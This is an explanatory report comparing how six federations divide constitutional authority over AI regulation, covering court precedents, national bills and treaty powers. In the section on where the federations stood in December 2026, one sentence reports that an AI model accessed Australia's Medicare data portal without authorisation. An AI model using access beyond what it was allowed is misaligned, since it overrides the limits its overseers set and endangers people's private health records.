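# How federations outside the United States divide authority over AI regulation

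## What a federation is and which parts of AI its laws can reach

A federation is a country whose constitution gives both a national government and regional governments powers that neither can take away on its own. Canada, Australia, India, Brazil, Germany and Switzerland are federations. The United Kingdom is not, because the parliament in London created Scotland's parliament by ordinary statute and could legally take back its powers. The regional governments are called states in Australia, India and Brazil, provinces in Canada, Länder (singular Land) in Germany, and cantons in Switzerland. The general term for all of these is constituent unit.

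Almost no federal constitution mentions artificial intelligence, and some, such as Canada's (1867) and Australia's (1901), are older than the computer. A government that wants to regulate AI therefore has to rely on an older power, such as its power over trade, crime, hospitals or its own civil service.

A power is exclusive when only one level of government may legislate. In Canada, for example, only the national Parliament can make laws about currency. A power is concurrent when both levels may legislate, with a rule for which law prevails in a conflict. Education is concurrent in India, so the national parliament and a state legislature can both pass laws about universities, and the national law normally prevails if they conflict. Residual power is authority over whatever the constitution does not list. Australia's constitution does not list schools, so they are a state matter.

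For a new technology, it matters a good deal who holds power over subjects the constitution does not assign. In Australia, Germany and Switzerland the constituent units hold it, and in Canada and India the national parliament does. If AI counted as a new subject, Canada's Parliament might therefore claim all of it. Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister, rejected that reading in the Canadian magazine Policy Options while a national AI bill (since lapsed) was before Parliament. He argued that AI is a bundle of existing national and provincial matters, so both levels can regulate it up to a point. This is a lawyer's argument, not a court ruling, but it fits how AI is used in practice, in jobs, clinics and tax offices that some government already regulates.

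Federations also differ in which level of government carries out the laws. Canada, Australia and India divide power mainly by subject, and the level responsible for a subject usually both makes and administers the law on it. In Germany and Switzerland, the national level makes most of the law and the constituent units carry it out, an arrangement known as administrative federalism. German traffic law is national, for example, but the officer who stops a speeding driver usually works for a Land. The difference is a matter of degree, since Indian state police enforce national criminal law, and German Länder and Swiss cantons still write their own laws on schools and policing.

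Brazil falls somewhere in between. Its national congress legislates on a long list of subjects, including civil, criminal and labour law. On others, such as health and education, national law sets general rules and the states fill in the detail. The states hold all other powers, but the national list is so long that few are left.

Germany, Austria and Belgium are also subject to European Union law. The EU AI Act applies directly in every member country and prevails over conflicting national or regional law, though national authorities do much of the enforcement. The German parliament therefore has far less room to design an AI law than the Indian parliament. Switzerland is outside the EU but closely tied to it. *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) points out that the country has to decide whether to align with the EU's rules or follow its own priorities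 and those of its cantons.

### Where law meets an AI system

"Regulating AI" can mean at least five different things, and a government with a strong claim to do one may have hardly any claim to do another.

Laws can reach the building of a model because training a large one takes a data centre, with its electricity, water and land, and a great deal of text and images that other people made. Australia's national government announced in July 2026 that it would oblige large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply, and promised artists control over the use of their work in training (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). But state governments control planning approval, so the data centre plan went to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders. In August they agreed to develop consistent standards together, with national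 legislation that would "complement, not duplicate" state planning processes (Prime Minister of Australia, *Meeting of National Cabinet*).

A government can also regulate how safe the model itself is. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a law for companies with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The duties would apply to companies "when operating in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). This wording lets a government regulate models trained abroad, which matters for any country that imports its AI.

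Laws can also reach AI when it is sold, and most of these laws are old. *Keep Australians safe*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, cites a Treasury review which found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as buyers of ordinary goods. The national government still plans to consult the states on small clarifications, because Australia's governments share a single consumer law.

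Deployment means putting a system to use, such as in hiring, policing or medicine. Constituent units tend to have their widest claims to authority here, because they often run the hospitals, schools and police. Several ministers within one government can also have a claim. Six Australian ministers, including those for employment, communications and industry, jointly issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

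Any government can set conditions on the AI it buys without claiming power over anyone else's purchases. Australia's national, state and territory ministers did this together in 2024, when they agreed on a common framework for checking AI in public services, according to iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework*. Governments can also regulate AI through privacy law, which applies to personal information wherever it goes and so can cover an AI system in training, in use, or both.

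### One hiring tool, several governments

Suppose a company in Toronto builds hiring software and sells it across Canada. The software reads CVs, scores the applicants and passes the best ones to a recruiter.

The company needs computing power, and data centres are largely a provincial responsibility. The national government's data-centre framework, published in September 2026, sets voluntary guidelines for companies. Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, reported that the national AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a conference provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth".

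The software learns from old CVs and processes new ones, so privacy law applies. Canada has a national privacy statute for business, and Quebec has its own law, Law 25, which regulates automated decisions that use personal information. Etemad (2026) describes both laws in *SCITUS*, a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations.

When an employer uses software to score job applicants, the industry determines which labour law governs the job. National law covers jobs at banks and airlines, because those industries fall under Parliament, and provincial law covers jobs at restaurants and shops. The same software may score applicants for jobs under either law.

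Different rules apply when the customer is a government. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates a system's likely effect on people at one of four levels. Ontario's 2024 public-sector statute covers the province's ministries, but as of July 2026 its AI provisions still needed regulations to give them effect. Manitoba passed its own public-sector AI law in June 2026.

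Etemad, who works for a compliance firm, counts five regulatory regimes that apply to an organisation operating nationally. That count is probably too high for this seller. The Ontario and Manitoba statutes cover the public sector, so a company that sells only to private employers mainly faces privacy law, labour law and the ordinary law against discrimination. It still answers to more than one government, but none has had to extend its powers, because they could already regulate labour, privacy and the civil service before the tool existed.

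In Brazil, fewer governments could claim authority over the same hiring tool, because labour law there is national. Brazil's pending AI bill lists job recruiting as a high-risk use, according to *all country summaries* from the University of Zurich's AI Policy Observatory. In Germany, the EU AI Act also treats hiring systems as high-risk, though a 2026 amendment delayed the resulting duties until December 2027. In India, labour is a concurrent subject, so the national parliament and every state legislature could each regulate the tool.

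### Where the six federations stood in December 2026

Apart from Germany, where the EU's law applies, none of the six had a general AI law in force. Canada has decided against one for now. Its government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not replace the lapsed bill and would rely on privacy reform and narrower measures (Etemad). In the same weeks, it released a new AI strategy and introduced a bill to keep children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). It also wants a Digital Safety Commission that could issue binding orders and fine companies up to $10 million or three percent of global revenue.

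Australia moved quickly in the other direction. In March 2026 the AI Policy Observatory still described it as having considered and rejected AI-specific law. In June an OpenAI model accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, without authorisation. By November Albanese had accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed and promised a dedicated regulator, but Parliament has not yet passed any of these measures.

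India's government has been moving slowly towards an AI law. S. Krishnan, the top official in its IT ministry, said in July that the time had probably come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Until then, the ministry is using existing rules for online platforms. Since February, these have given platforms three hours to take down AI-generated content that a court or competent authority flags. In October the minister promised a consultation paper within a month, as the foundation of a regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). On 6 December the ministry said the paper had been delayed because of developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper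 delayed* (2026).

Brazil's bill is the most complete and has been stalled the longest. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). At the start of October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

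In the table, a market surveillance authority is the public body that checks whether AI systems on sale or in use comply with the EU AI Act.

| Federation | National AI law or bill | Main measures by constituent units | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No general AI law; privacy bill C-36 tabled June 2026 | Quebec's Law 25 on automated decisions; public-sector AI statutes in Ontario and Manitoba | National and provincial privacy regulators; Digital Safety Commission proposed |
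| Australia | None in force; data-centre standards due early 2027; frontier-model law announced November 2026 | State planning approval for data centres; joint 2024 framework for government use | Existing regulators; AI regulator announced |
| India | None; consultation paper delayed | Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy on safe and ethical AI in government | IT ministry and courts, under rules for online platforms |
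| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, passed by the Senate, pending in the lower house | AI laws in the state of Goiás | Existing regulators; the bill provides for an AI authority |
| Germany | EU AI Act | Schleswig-Holstein's 2022 law on AI in public administration | Market surveillance authorities; European Commission for general-purpose models |
| Switzerland | No general AI law; since February 2025 the government has planned to amend existing laws | Cantonal data protection laws, which bind cantonal authorities | Existing national and cantonal regulators |

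### The Forum of Federations workshop

Researchers have only begun to compare these countries. In May 2026 the Forum of Federations, an international organisation that studies federal government, and the journal *Publius* brought 17 experts from nine countries to Washington for two days on AI and federalism. Whittington and colleagues published the results in July and called the subject "currently underexplored". Their report summarises a conversation and contains no measurements. Australia, which announced its data-centre law that same month, was not represented. The report is still a useful guide to what specialists think is happening, and it groups their observations under four themes.

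Constituent units differ enormously in money, skills and infrastructure. Goiás was the first Brazilian state to pass its own AI laws and set up formal AI education, while some other states have barely started. The participants mostly saw this asymmetry as an obstacle to a coherent national approach, though they acknowledged that it lets a state fit its rules to local needs.

Germany has set up a Permanent Conference of Digital Ministers to help the national government and the Länder coordinate on AI, after years in which each Land digitised its administration in its own way. The conference cannot make binding decisions, so its results depend on ministers carrying out what they agree to.

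The third is the gap between strategy and implementation. National governments write AI strategies, but the constituent units and towns that have to carry them out lack the staff or budget. The report names Pakistan, Ethiopia and Brazil as places where this is proving hard. Some of the gap is deliberate, because constituent units have no duty to follow the national lead on subjects that are exclusively theirs. For readers interested in safety, this theme needs some care, since much of the gap the report describes is governments' slow adoption of AI. That is a different failure from slow regulation, although a state that is slow to adopt AI may also be slow to regulate it.

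The last theme is politics. AI divides parties and governments more than earlier digital projects did. Participants said that in Germany, for example, AI is a lower priority than economic growth and territorial security. Data centres are the most contentious issue, especially in states and provinces already short of water or power.

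## Which constitutional powers could support a national AI law

When a government bases an AI law on an older power, such as trade or crime, a court may have to decide whether the law falls under that power. The court does this by classifying the law, which means deciding what it is mainly about. Even a sensible and popular law can fail because the wrong parliament passed it.

### How courts classify a law

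Canadian judges begin with a law's purpose and effect. To find the purpose, they read the statute and the debates that led to it. To find the effect, they ask whom it binds and what those people would have to do differently. They then sum up the law's main subject in a short phrase and look for the power listed in the constitution that fits it best. If that power belongs to the legislature that passed the law, the law stands, even if it has side effects on subjects that belong to the other level of government.

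Environmental law is a useful precedent for AI because Canada's 1867 constitution lists neither subject. *The Distribution of Legislative Powers* (Brideau and Brosseau, 2019), a background paper from Canada's Library of Parliament, explains how courts place each environmental law under a heading the constitution does list. Parliament controls fisheries, for example, so it can pass a law that is mainly about protecting fish, but a law that affects fisheries only incidentally may belong to the provinces. Courts also treat the constitution's division of subjects as complete, so even a subject nobody had thought of in 1867 has to fit under an existing power.

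A lot depends on the short phrase used to describe a law. Suppose Parliament required companies to audit their hiring software for bias. The law would look national if it were described as regulating software sales across provincial borders, but mostly provincial if it were described as regulating fair treatment at work. Lawyers therefore argue about the description before they argue about which power applies, and a government that wants its law to survive will draft it so that the favourable description is also the natural one.

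Australia's High Court applies a looser test than Canada's courts. It upholds a national law that has a real connection to any listed power, without looking for the law's single main subject. Parliament's motive rarely matters. In the *Murphyores* case (1976), the court held that a national minister could consider damage to Fraser Island when deciding whether to allow exports of its mineral sands. The national parliament had power over exports, though not over the environment. The same AI statute can therefore be harder to uphold in Canada than in Australia.

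### A testing law for frontier models

Suppose each of the six national parliaments passed the same Frontier Model Testing Act. Nobody could release a frontier model in the country, whether by selling it, offering it online or publishing it for download, until an approved laboratory had tested it. The laboratory would check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. A national regulator would write the tests. Releasing a model without a certificate would be an offence punishable by a large fine.

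No top court in the six countries appears to have ruled on which level of government has power over AI. The conclusions below are therefore predictions based on the leading cases, which are about apples, securities, genetic tests and carbon prices.

### Canada

Canadian courts have read Parliament's power over "the regulation of trade and commerce" narrowly since the nineteenth century, though the phrase sounds wide enough to cover almost any AI law. They do so because the provinces have power over "property and civil rights", which includes contracts and most local business. Daly's *Regulatory Authority in Canada* traces how judges split the trade power into two branches, one for trade that crosses a border and one for trade across the country as a whole.

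Past rulings on the cross-border branch are discouraging. In 1916 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck down a national licensing scheme for insurance companies, holding that Parliament could not use a licence to control a particular trade inside a province. In *Dominion Stores* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four against national grades for farm produce, in a case about apples that a shop had sold locally. A certificate that every developer needs before release looks rather like the insurance licence, and a national safety standard rather like the apple grade.

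Imported models are easier for Parliament to regulate. In *Caloil* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling imported oil in part of the country. The ban affected sales within a single province, but the Court found that it was an integral part of controlling imports. Most of the frontier models that Canadians use come from foreign companies, so Parliament could present testing as a condition of importing a model. That condition would not cover a model that a Toronto company built and sold only in Ontario.

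For the branch that covers trade across the whole country, the leading case is *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld national competition law. Chief Justice Dickson listed five signs that a law belongs there:

1. It is part of a general regulatory scheme.
2. An agency oversees the scheme continuously.
3. It concerns trade as a whole and not one industry.
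4. The provinces could not constitutionally pass it, alone or together.
5. Leaving out one province would endanger the scheme in the others.

A law need not meet all five indicators to survive. The Testing Act has a regulator and a general scheme, and it would not work if one province stayed out, because people everywhere could download a model released there. Its weakness is that it regulates one industry. The government could make the plausible but untested argument that companies in every sector now build on a handful of general-purpose models, so a dangerous one is a problem for trade in general.

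Two later rulings on securities show how much the drafting matters. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a national securities act because it regulated the day-to-day business of trading, which had long been provincial. Daly concludes that Parliament has no role in regulating even a Canada-wide industry unless there is a "constitutional gap", a term the court never defined. This seems too pessimistic, because in a 2018 reference (a government's request for a court's opinion on a law) the same court approved a narrower draft law on systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and damages the whole economy. Each province could have legislated on that risk, but none could bind its future legislature to stay in a joint scheme, and one withdrawal could expose the others.

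In Canada, a federal law that covered only severe harm from frontier models would resemble the draft Capital Markets Stability Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2018. A general AI act that covered every chatbot and CV-screening tool in the country would be closer to the proposed Securities Act, which the Court rejected in 2011.

The criminal law power is probably a safer basis. According to Brideau and Brosseau, a law made under it needs a prohibition, a penalty for breaking it, and a proper criminal purpose such as public safety or health. Parliament has used this power to restrict tobacco advertising, control guns and keep toxic substances out of the environment. The Testing Act bans release without testing, sets fines for ignoring the ban and aims to protect the public, so on its face it qualifies.

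The closest precedent is Canada's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* reference of 2020. The statute barred companies from demanding a genetic test, or its results, as a condition of a contract. Parliament had passed it against the cabinet's wishes, and the national government's own lawyers argued that it was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. Three of the nine judges held that Parliament may act on a "reasoned apprehension of harm". That reasoning could help an AI law, because the worst harms people fear from frontier models have not happened. But the other two judges in the majority relied on narrower reasoning about health, and the four dissenters thought the statute was really about contracts and insurance.

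A criminal law can also contain only limited detail. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down much of a national law on assisted reproduction because those parts regulated medical practice and research instead of suppressing something harmful. A short provision banning the release of untested models should survive, but a long code governing how laboratories train and document their models would be at greater risk of being struck down.

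Parliament could also rely on the national concern test. This comes from its power to make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada, which is the source of its residual power. The Supreme Court restated the test in 2021, when six of nine judges upheld a national minimum price on carbon emissions that applies where a province's own price is too low. It has three steps:

1. The national government must show, with evidence, that the matter is of real concern to Canada as a whole.
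2. The matter must have "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility". It has to be specific and different in kind from what provinces normally regulate, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it themselves. Judges look for signs that one province's refusal to take part would undermine the scheme and cause grave harm outside its borders.
3. The effect on provincial power must be acceptable, given how the constitution divides authority.

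Courts apply the test sparingly because Parliament gains permanent power over any matter that passes. Pelletier argued in Policy Options that AI does not pass because it lacks singleness and distinctiveness, and he found it difficult to see how the national government could show that the provinces were unable to act. His argument is convincing for AI as a whole, which ranges from tax software to hospital scanners. It is weaker against the Testing Act, since one province that allowed untested releases could endanger people in all the others. A government would still probably rely on criminal law first, because it could win on that ground without asking judges to give Parliament permanent power over a new subject.

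### Australia

The Testing Act would be much easier to justify under Australia's constitution. Section 51 lets the national parliament make laws about foreign corporations and about trading or financial corporations formed in Australia. The scope of this power was uncertain for decades. In the *Work Choices* case (2006), several states challenged a national workplace law that displaced much of their own labour law for company employees. The High Court upheld the law five to two. On the majority's reading, Parliament can regulate a corporation's activities, its business relationships and the conduct of its employees.

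Companies build nearly all frontier models, and most of these companies are foreign, so the section's wording covers them. The frontier-model law that Anthony Albanese announced in November 2026 also puts its duties on companies, although his government could rely on other powers.

Australia's corporations power leaves a gap, because an individual who modifies and publishes an open model is not a corporation, and neither is a state government department. The communications power fills some of this gap. It covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services", and the High Court has applied it to radio and television. It probably reaches anyone who offers a model over the internet. To avoid both powers, an individual or department would have to supply the model offline, for instance on a hard drive. Australia can also use a treaty to widen its national power, but it would hardly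 need one for this statute.

### India

India's constitution has three lists of subjects, one for the Union (the national level), one for the states and one that they share. Anything missing from all three goes to the Union parliament under Article 248. Pelletier's objection to residual power, that AI is a bundle of old subjects, could also be raised in India, but it is weaker there. In *Union of India v. H.S. Dhillon* (1971), a case about a wealth tax, the Supreme Court held that the Union parliament can legislate on any subject that is not on the state list, and nobody has to identify the exact entry that supports the law.

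The state list has no entry for computing or software. It includes public order, police and public health, and a state that objected to the Testing Act would cite these because the tests are meant to prevent attacks and epidemics. But Indian judges classify a law by its main subject, so they would probably treat the effect on public order as incidental. The Union could also cite its exclusive power over telephones, broadcasting and "other like forms of communication".

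Indian states sometimes win disputes with the Union over legislative power. In 2024 a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court held, with one dissent, that the states' power over "intoxicating liquor" extends to industrial alcohol, which is not meant for drinking. If the court read the states' power over "public order" as broadly, the Union's case for a national AI law would be weaker, though still stronger than the states' case against it.

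### Brazil

Brazil's constitution comes closest to naming AI. Article 22 lists the matters on which the Union legislates, including an entry for water, energy, *informática* (computing), telecommunications and broadcasting, and others for civil, commercial and criminal law. A national law that requires software to be tested before release fits easily under the computing entry, and a criminal offence for skipping the tests fits under criminal law.

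Article 24 of Brazil's constitution limits the Union to general rules on some subjects, including consumer protection, health, and science and technology. If the Supreme Federal Court decided that the Testing Act was mainly about product safety or technology, the duty to test would remain valid, but a state could argue that the detailed test procedures were not general rules. The court has tended to favour the Union in such disputes, but a sensible drafter would still put the duty in the statute and leave the test procedures to the regulator.

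### Germany

Without the European Union, the Testing Act would fall under Article 74 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which lists economic affairs among the concurrent powers. For economic affairs and some other concurrent powers, Article 72 allows the national parliament to legislate only where a national rule is necessary for equivalent living conditions across the country or for legal or economic unity. The Federal Constitutional Court enforced this condition in 2015, when it struck down a national childcare allowance because the government had not shown that the country needed a national law for it. The Testing Act should meet the condition, since sixteen different release rules would make little sense for a product that anyone can download.

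The question hardly arises in practice because the EU AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. If Germany also required its own certificate, that would obstruct the single market the Act is meant to protect, and German courts would probably have to set the requirement aside. Germany can still make its own rules for AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act does not apply to those uses.

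The EU also needed a power to base its AI Act on, and it relied mainly on its power to remove obstacles to trade between member countries. That power has limits. In 2000, after a challenge by Germany, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because it did too little to help the market work. The AI Act has a stronger legal basis because companies sell the same models in all 27 countries.

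### Switzerland

Because Article 3 of the Swiss constitution gives residual power to the cantons, the Confederation (the national level) needs a specific article to support the Testing Act. It has two good candidates. Article 95 lets it regulate private economic activity, which covers a company that sells access to a model. Article 122 gives it power over civil law, so it could also make developers liable for the damage that an untested model causes. Neither article fits a cantonal university that releases a model for free, so a drafter would need to find further support for that case.

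A Swiss court could not strike down the Testing Act even if the Act exceeded the national government's constitutional powers. Article 190 of the constitution requires courts to apply national statutes, so the national government and parliament have to judge the limits of their own power. Voters can still reject a statute. If 50,000 of them sign a petition within 100 days, it goes to a referendum, where opponents can argue that it violates the rights of the cantons or object on any other ground.

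| Federation | Strongest power for the Testing Act | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Criminal law | A detailed code could look like regulation of an industry, which is mostly provincial |
| Australia | Corporations power, with communications in support | Individuals and state agencies that release models offline |
| India | Residual power, with communications in support | A broad reading of the states' power over public order |
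| Brazil | Article 22, computing and telecommunications | If Article 24 applies, the Union may set only general rules |
| Germany | The EU's power over the internal market, already used for the AI Act | Little room for a separate German law outside defence and national security |
| Switzerland | Article 95, private economic activity | Developers with no commercial aim; a possible referendum |

The Act could survive in some form in all six countries. A careless draft would do the most damage in Canada. India and Australia leave the national parliament the most freedom.

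A country can also remove the doubt by amending its constitution, as some Mexican legislators want to do. Mexico's states hold the powers that the constitution does not give to the national level. In August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, a senior deputy in the governing party, Morena, proposed an amendment to let Congress pass laws on the use of AI systems, according to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) reported that it would change section XVII of Article 73, which already covers telecommunications and the internet. In mid-September deputies were still discussing what they would do once the constitutional reform passed, according to La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes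 in Congress and the approval of a majority of state legislatures.

### Canada's lapsed AI bill

Canada's national government had to choose which powers to rely on when it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The act would have set common requirements for the design, development and use of AI systems, with the heaviest duties on "high-impact" ones. To stay within the trade power, the government applied these requirements only to activities "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". The act would also have made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a seriously harmful system available.

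Pelletier thought this was valid under the trade and criminal law powers. He also called the bill very timid on AI. He meant this partly as good news for Quebec and the other provinces, because it left them plenty of room to regulate AI themselves.

David Fraser, a privacy lawyer from Halifax, told the House of Commons committee studying the bill that the same wording would leave "significant gaps" in where the national law could apply, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that a small company in Nova Scotia or British Columbia that starts using an AI system is usually outside Parliament's authority, as is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

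Pelletier and Fraser can both be right, because a law can be valid and still miss most of the people who use AI. Fraser's small companies mainly raise problems of deployment, which the provinces can regulate if they choose. A company that sells a frontier model worldwide takes part in international trade, so the bill's wording would have covered it. Fraser's university researcher is a harder case for safety, because someone could build a dangerous model at a university and publish it without engaging in trade. The bill's criminal offences did not depend on trade, but the one for harmful systems applied only after serious harm or damage had occurred. A ban on releasing untested models, based on the criminal law power, would have covered the researcher before any harm occurred.

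The bill never reached a court. It died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, Mach (2026) interviewed two technology lawyers about "AI for All", the June 2026 strategy in which the government chose narrower measures over a replacement bill. Ariel Laver said companies had complained that the old bill might be even stricter than the EU's AI Act. Max Jarvie said the strategy mostly addressed harmful uses such as deepfakes, with much less on how companies develop AI. He called this a "legislative gap" and thought the government had left it deliberately, to keep Canada at the forefront of AI development.

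If Jarvie is right, Canada's lack of a testing law has more to do with industrial policy than with the constitution. Parliament probably has the power to pass a narrow testing law.

### Bill C-34 and chatbots

The most important AI measure now before the Canadian Parliament is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. Besides social media, it covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting relationship with a user, such as a friendship or therapy, according to the Western Standard. Operators would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content or behave harmfully, and have emergency measures for users in crisis. They would also have to protect children and publish safety plans, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Penalties for offences could reach $20 million or five percent of global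 revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

This law concerns how a chatbot treats its users. The duties the government lists do not include outside testing before release, and they would do little about a model that helps a willing user plan an attack on someone else's computer network.

The bill's stated purposes include promoting the safety of Canadians and protecting children's physical and mental health, according to BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*. Safety and health are both accepted purposes for criminal law, so Parliament's criminal law power could support the bill. But much of the bill consists of duties, safety plans and powers for the proposed Digital Safety Commission, and a province could argue that this is ordinary regulation of business. The government could then rely on Parliament's power over communications that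 cross provincial borders, which already supports national control of broadcasting.

A dispute over how Bill C-34 should define hate speech complicates the criminal law argument. Conservatives want the bill to use the stricter definition from criminal law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the government's obvious reply is that C-34 is not criminal legislation and sends nobody to jail. That reply works well in committee, but it would be less helpful in court if the government later defended the bill under its criminal law power. Judges, however, look at what a law does rather than what politicians call it.

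Canada's constitution has already limited what Bill C-34 can contain. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's children's hospital, told the committee studying the bill that regulation should come with education about the internet and better mental health services for young people. MediaPolicy.ca expected her proposal to fail because education and mental health services are provincial responsibilities. A national law can require a chatbot to direct a suicidal teenager to help, but the provinces decide how much help is available.

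C-34 also has to comply with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, because a law within Parliament's powers can still violate rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on the bill and the Charter, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights at stake. The ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which does not apply to chatbots, is the most likely target for a challenge. If a court struck down only the ban, the chatbot duties could remain.

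As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still in committee. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that MPs debated it in October and that the heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said at the start of December that he was open to amendments (Global News, *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*). One day of public testimony remained, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. If the bill passes, setting up the regulator will take about 18 months (paNOW, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026), so Canada's first national rules for chatbots may have nobody to enforce them until the second half of 2028.

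## When an international AI treaty adds to national power

A national government has its powers over trade, crime and communications whether or not it uses them, but it gains power from a treaty only if it chooses to sign one. Suppose the provinces in a federation run the hospitals, and the national government signs a treaty promising that patients will be able to challenge automated decisions. In Canada, Australia and India, that promise does not change domestic law until a legislature passes a statute implementing it. Signing the treaty gives the national government power over hospitals if the national parliament can pass that statute. If only the provinces can, the national government has made a promise it cannot keep on its own.

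### Canada: the Labour Conventions case

In 1935 Canada's Parliament passed three statutes on weekly rest, working hours and minimum wages. The statutes implemented International Labour Organization conventions that Canada had ratified, but the provinces have authority over working conditions in most industries. The Supreme Court of Canada split three to three on whether the statutes were valid. In 1937 the Privy Council in London struck down all three.

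Lord Atkin, who wrote the ruling, distinguished making a treaty from carrying it out. The national cabinet may sign a treaty on any subject, but carrying it out may require legislation, and the power to legislate depends on the law's subject. A law on working hours has the same subject whether or not it implements a treaty. The treaty power in the 1867 constitution did not apply, because it covered only treaties that Britain had made for the Empire, and Canada had joined these conventions in its own right. Atkin worried that the national government could otherwise take over a provincial subject just by reaching an agreement with a foreign country. He also denied that his ruling left Canada helpless, since Parliament and the provinces could together carry out any treaty.

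Atkin described the division of powers as "watertight compartments". Pelletier, who quotes the phrase in Policy Options, notes that the Supreme Court has since relaxed the division, and in 2015 endorsed a flexible view that lets both levels of government legislate where their subjects overlap. The rule on treaties still stands. In its 2021 ruling on carbon prices, the court accepted that an international agreement can help show that a matter differs in kind from ordinary provincial business, but it did not accept that an agreement settles the question. A treaty on frontier models would therefore help Parliament argue that it has jurisdiction over them, but would not itself extend Parliament's powers.

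The main objection to the ruling is that the government that negotiates treaties for Canada cannot guarantee that Canada will comply with them. Lord Wright, one of the judges who heard the case, criticised the ruling in print in 1955. In practice, the national government usually gets the provinces to agree before it ratifies a treaty, which works but is slow. Canada signed the UN convention on disability rights in 2007 and ratified it with provincial support in 2010, a delay long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

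### Australia: the Tasmanian Dam case

In the early 1980s Tasmania's government planned a dam that would have flooded part of a wilderness on the World Heritage List. Australia had joined the 1972 World Heritage Convention, which commits countries to protect listed sites. In 1983 the national parliament passed a law to stop the dam. Tasmania argued in the High Court that dams and land use were state matters, and lost four to three.

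Australia's national parliament has power over "external affairs". The majority held that carrying out a real treaty obligation is an external affair, whatever the treaty's subject. By then, countries were making treaties on many matters that had once been purely domestic, and a narrower reading would have kept Australia from playing a full part in them.

The power has limits. The law must be a reasonable way of carrying out the treaty, and the High Court struck down parts of the 1983 statute that went further than the Convention. The treaty must be genuine, not a device for gaining power. It must also be specific enough for countries to know what to do, as the court explained in a 1996 labour law case. The national parliament also cannot use a treaty to stop the states from functioning as governments.

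Chief Justice Harry Gibbs, who dissented, objected that countries could make a treaty on almost any subject, so the national government could acquire power over nearly anything. If Australia and New Zealand signed a detailed agreement on AI tutors, for example, Australia's national parliament could regulate software in state schools. A state could call the agreement a sham, but the High Court has yet to strike down a law for that reason. Gibbs was right that the power can extend that far. The requirement that the law fit the treaty protects the states more than the sham argument does, because many treaties are vague.

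### India, Brazil and the European federations

Article 253 of India's constitution explicitly lets the Union parliament make any law needed to implement a treaty, even on a subject from the state list. It also covers "any decision made at any international conference, association or other body", so India may not need a treaty to use this power. The Union's main environmental statute, for example, cites decisions taken at a UN conference in 1972. India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, but that document mostly records shared concerns, and a detailed AI law would be only loosely connected to it. One objection to Article 253 is that the Union can sign a treaty without consulting the states whose powers it will then override.

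Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has also allowed treaties to cover matters reserved to the states. The constitution forbids the federal government to grant exemptions from state taxes. In 2007 the court held that a treaty could still grant them, because the federal government signs treaties on behalf of the whole country, not just itself.

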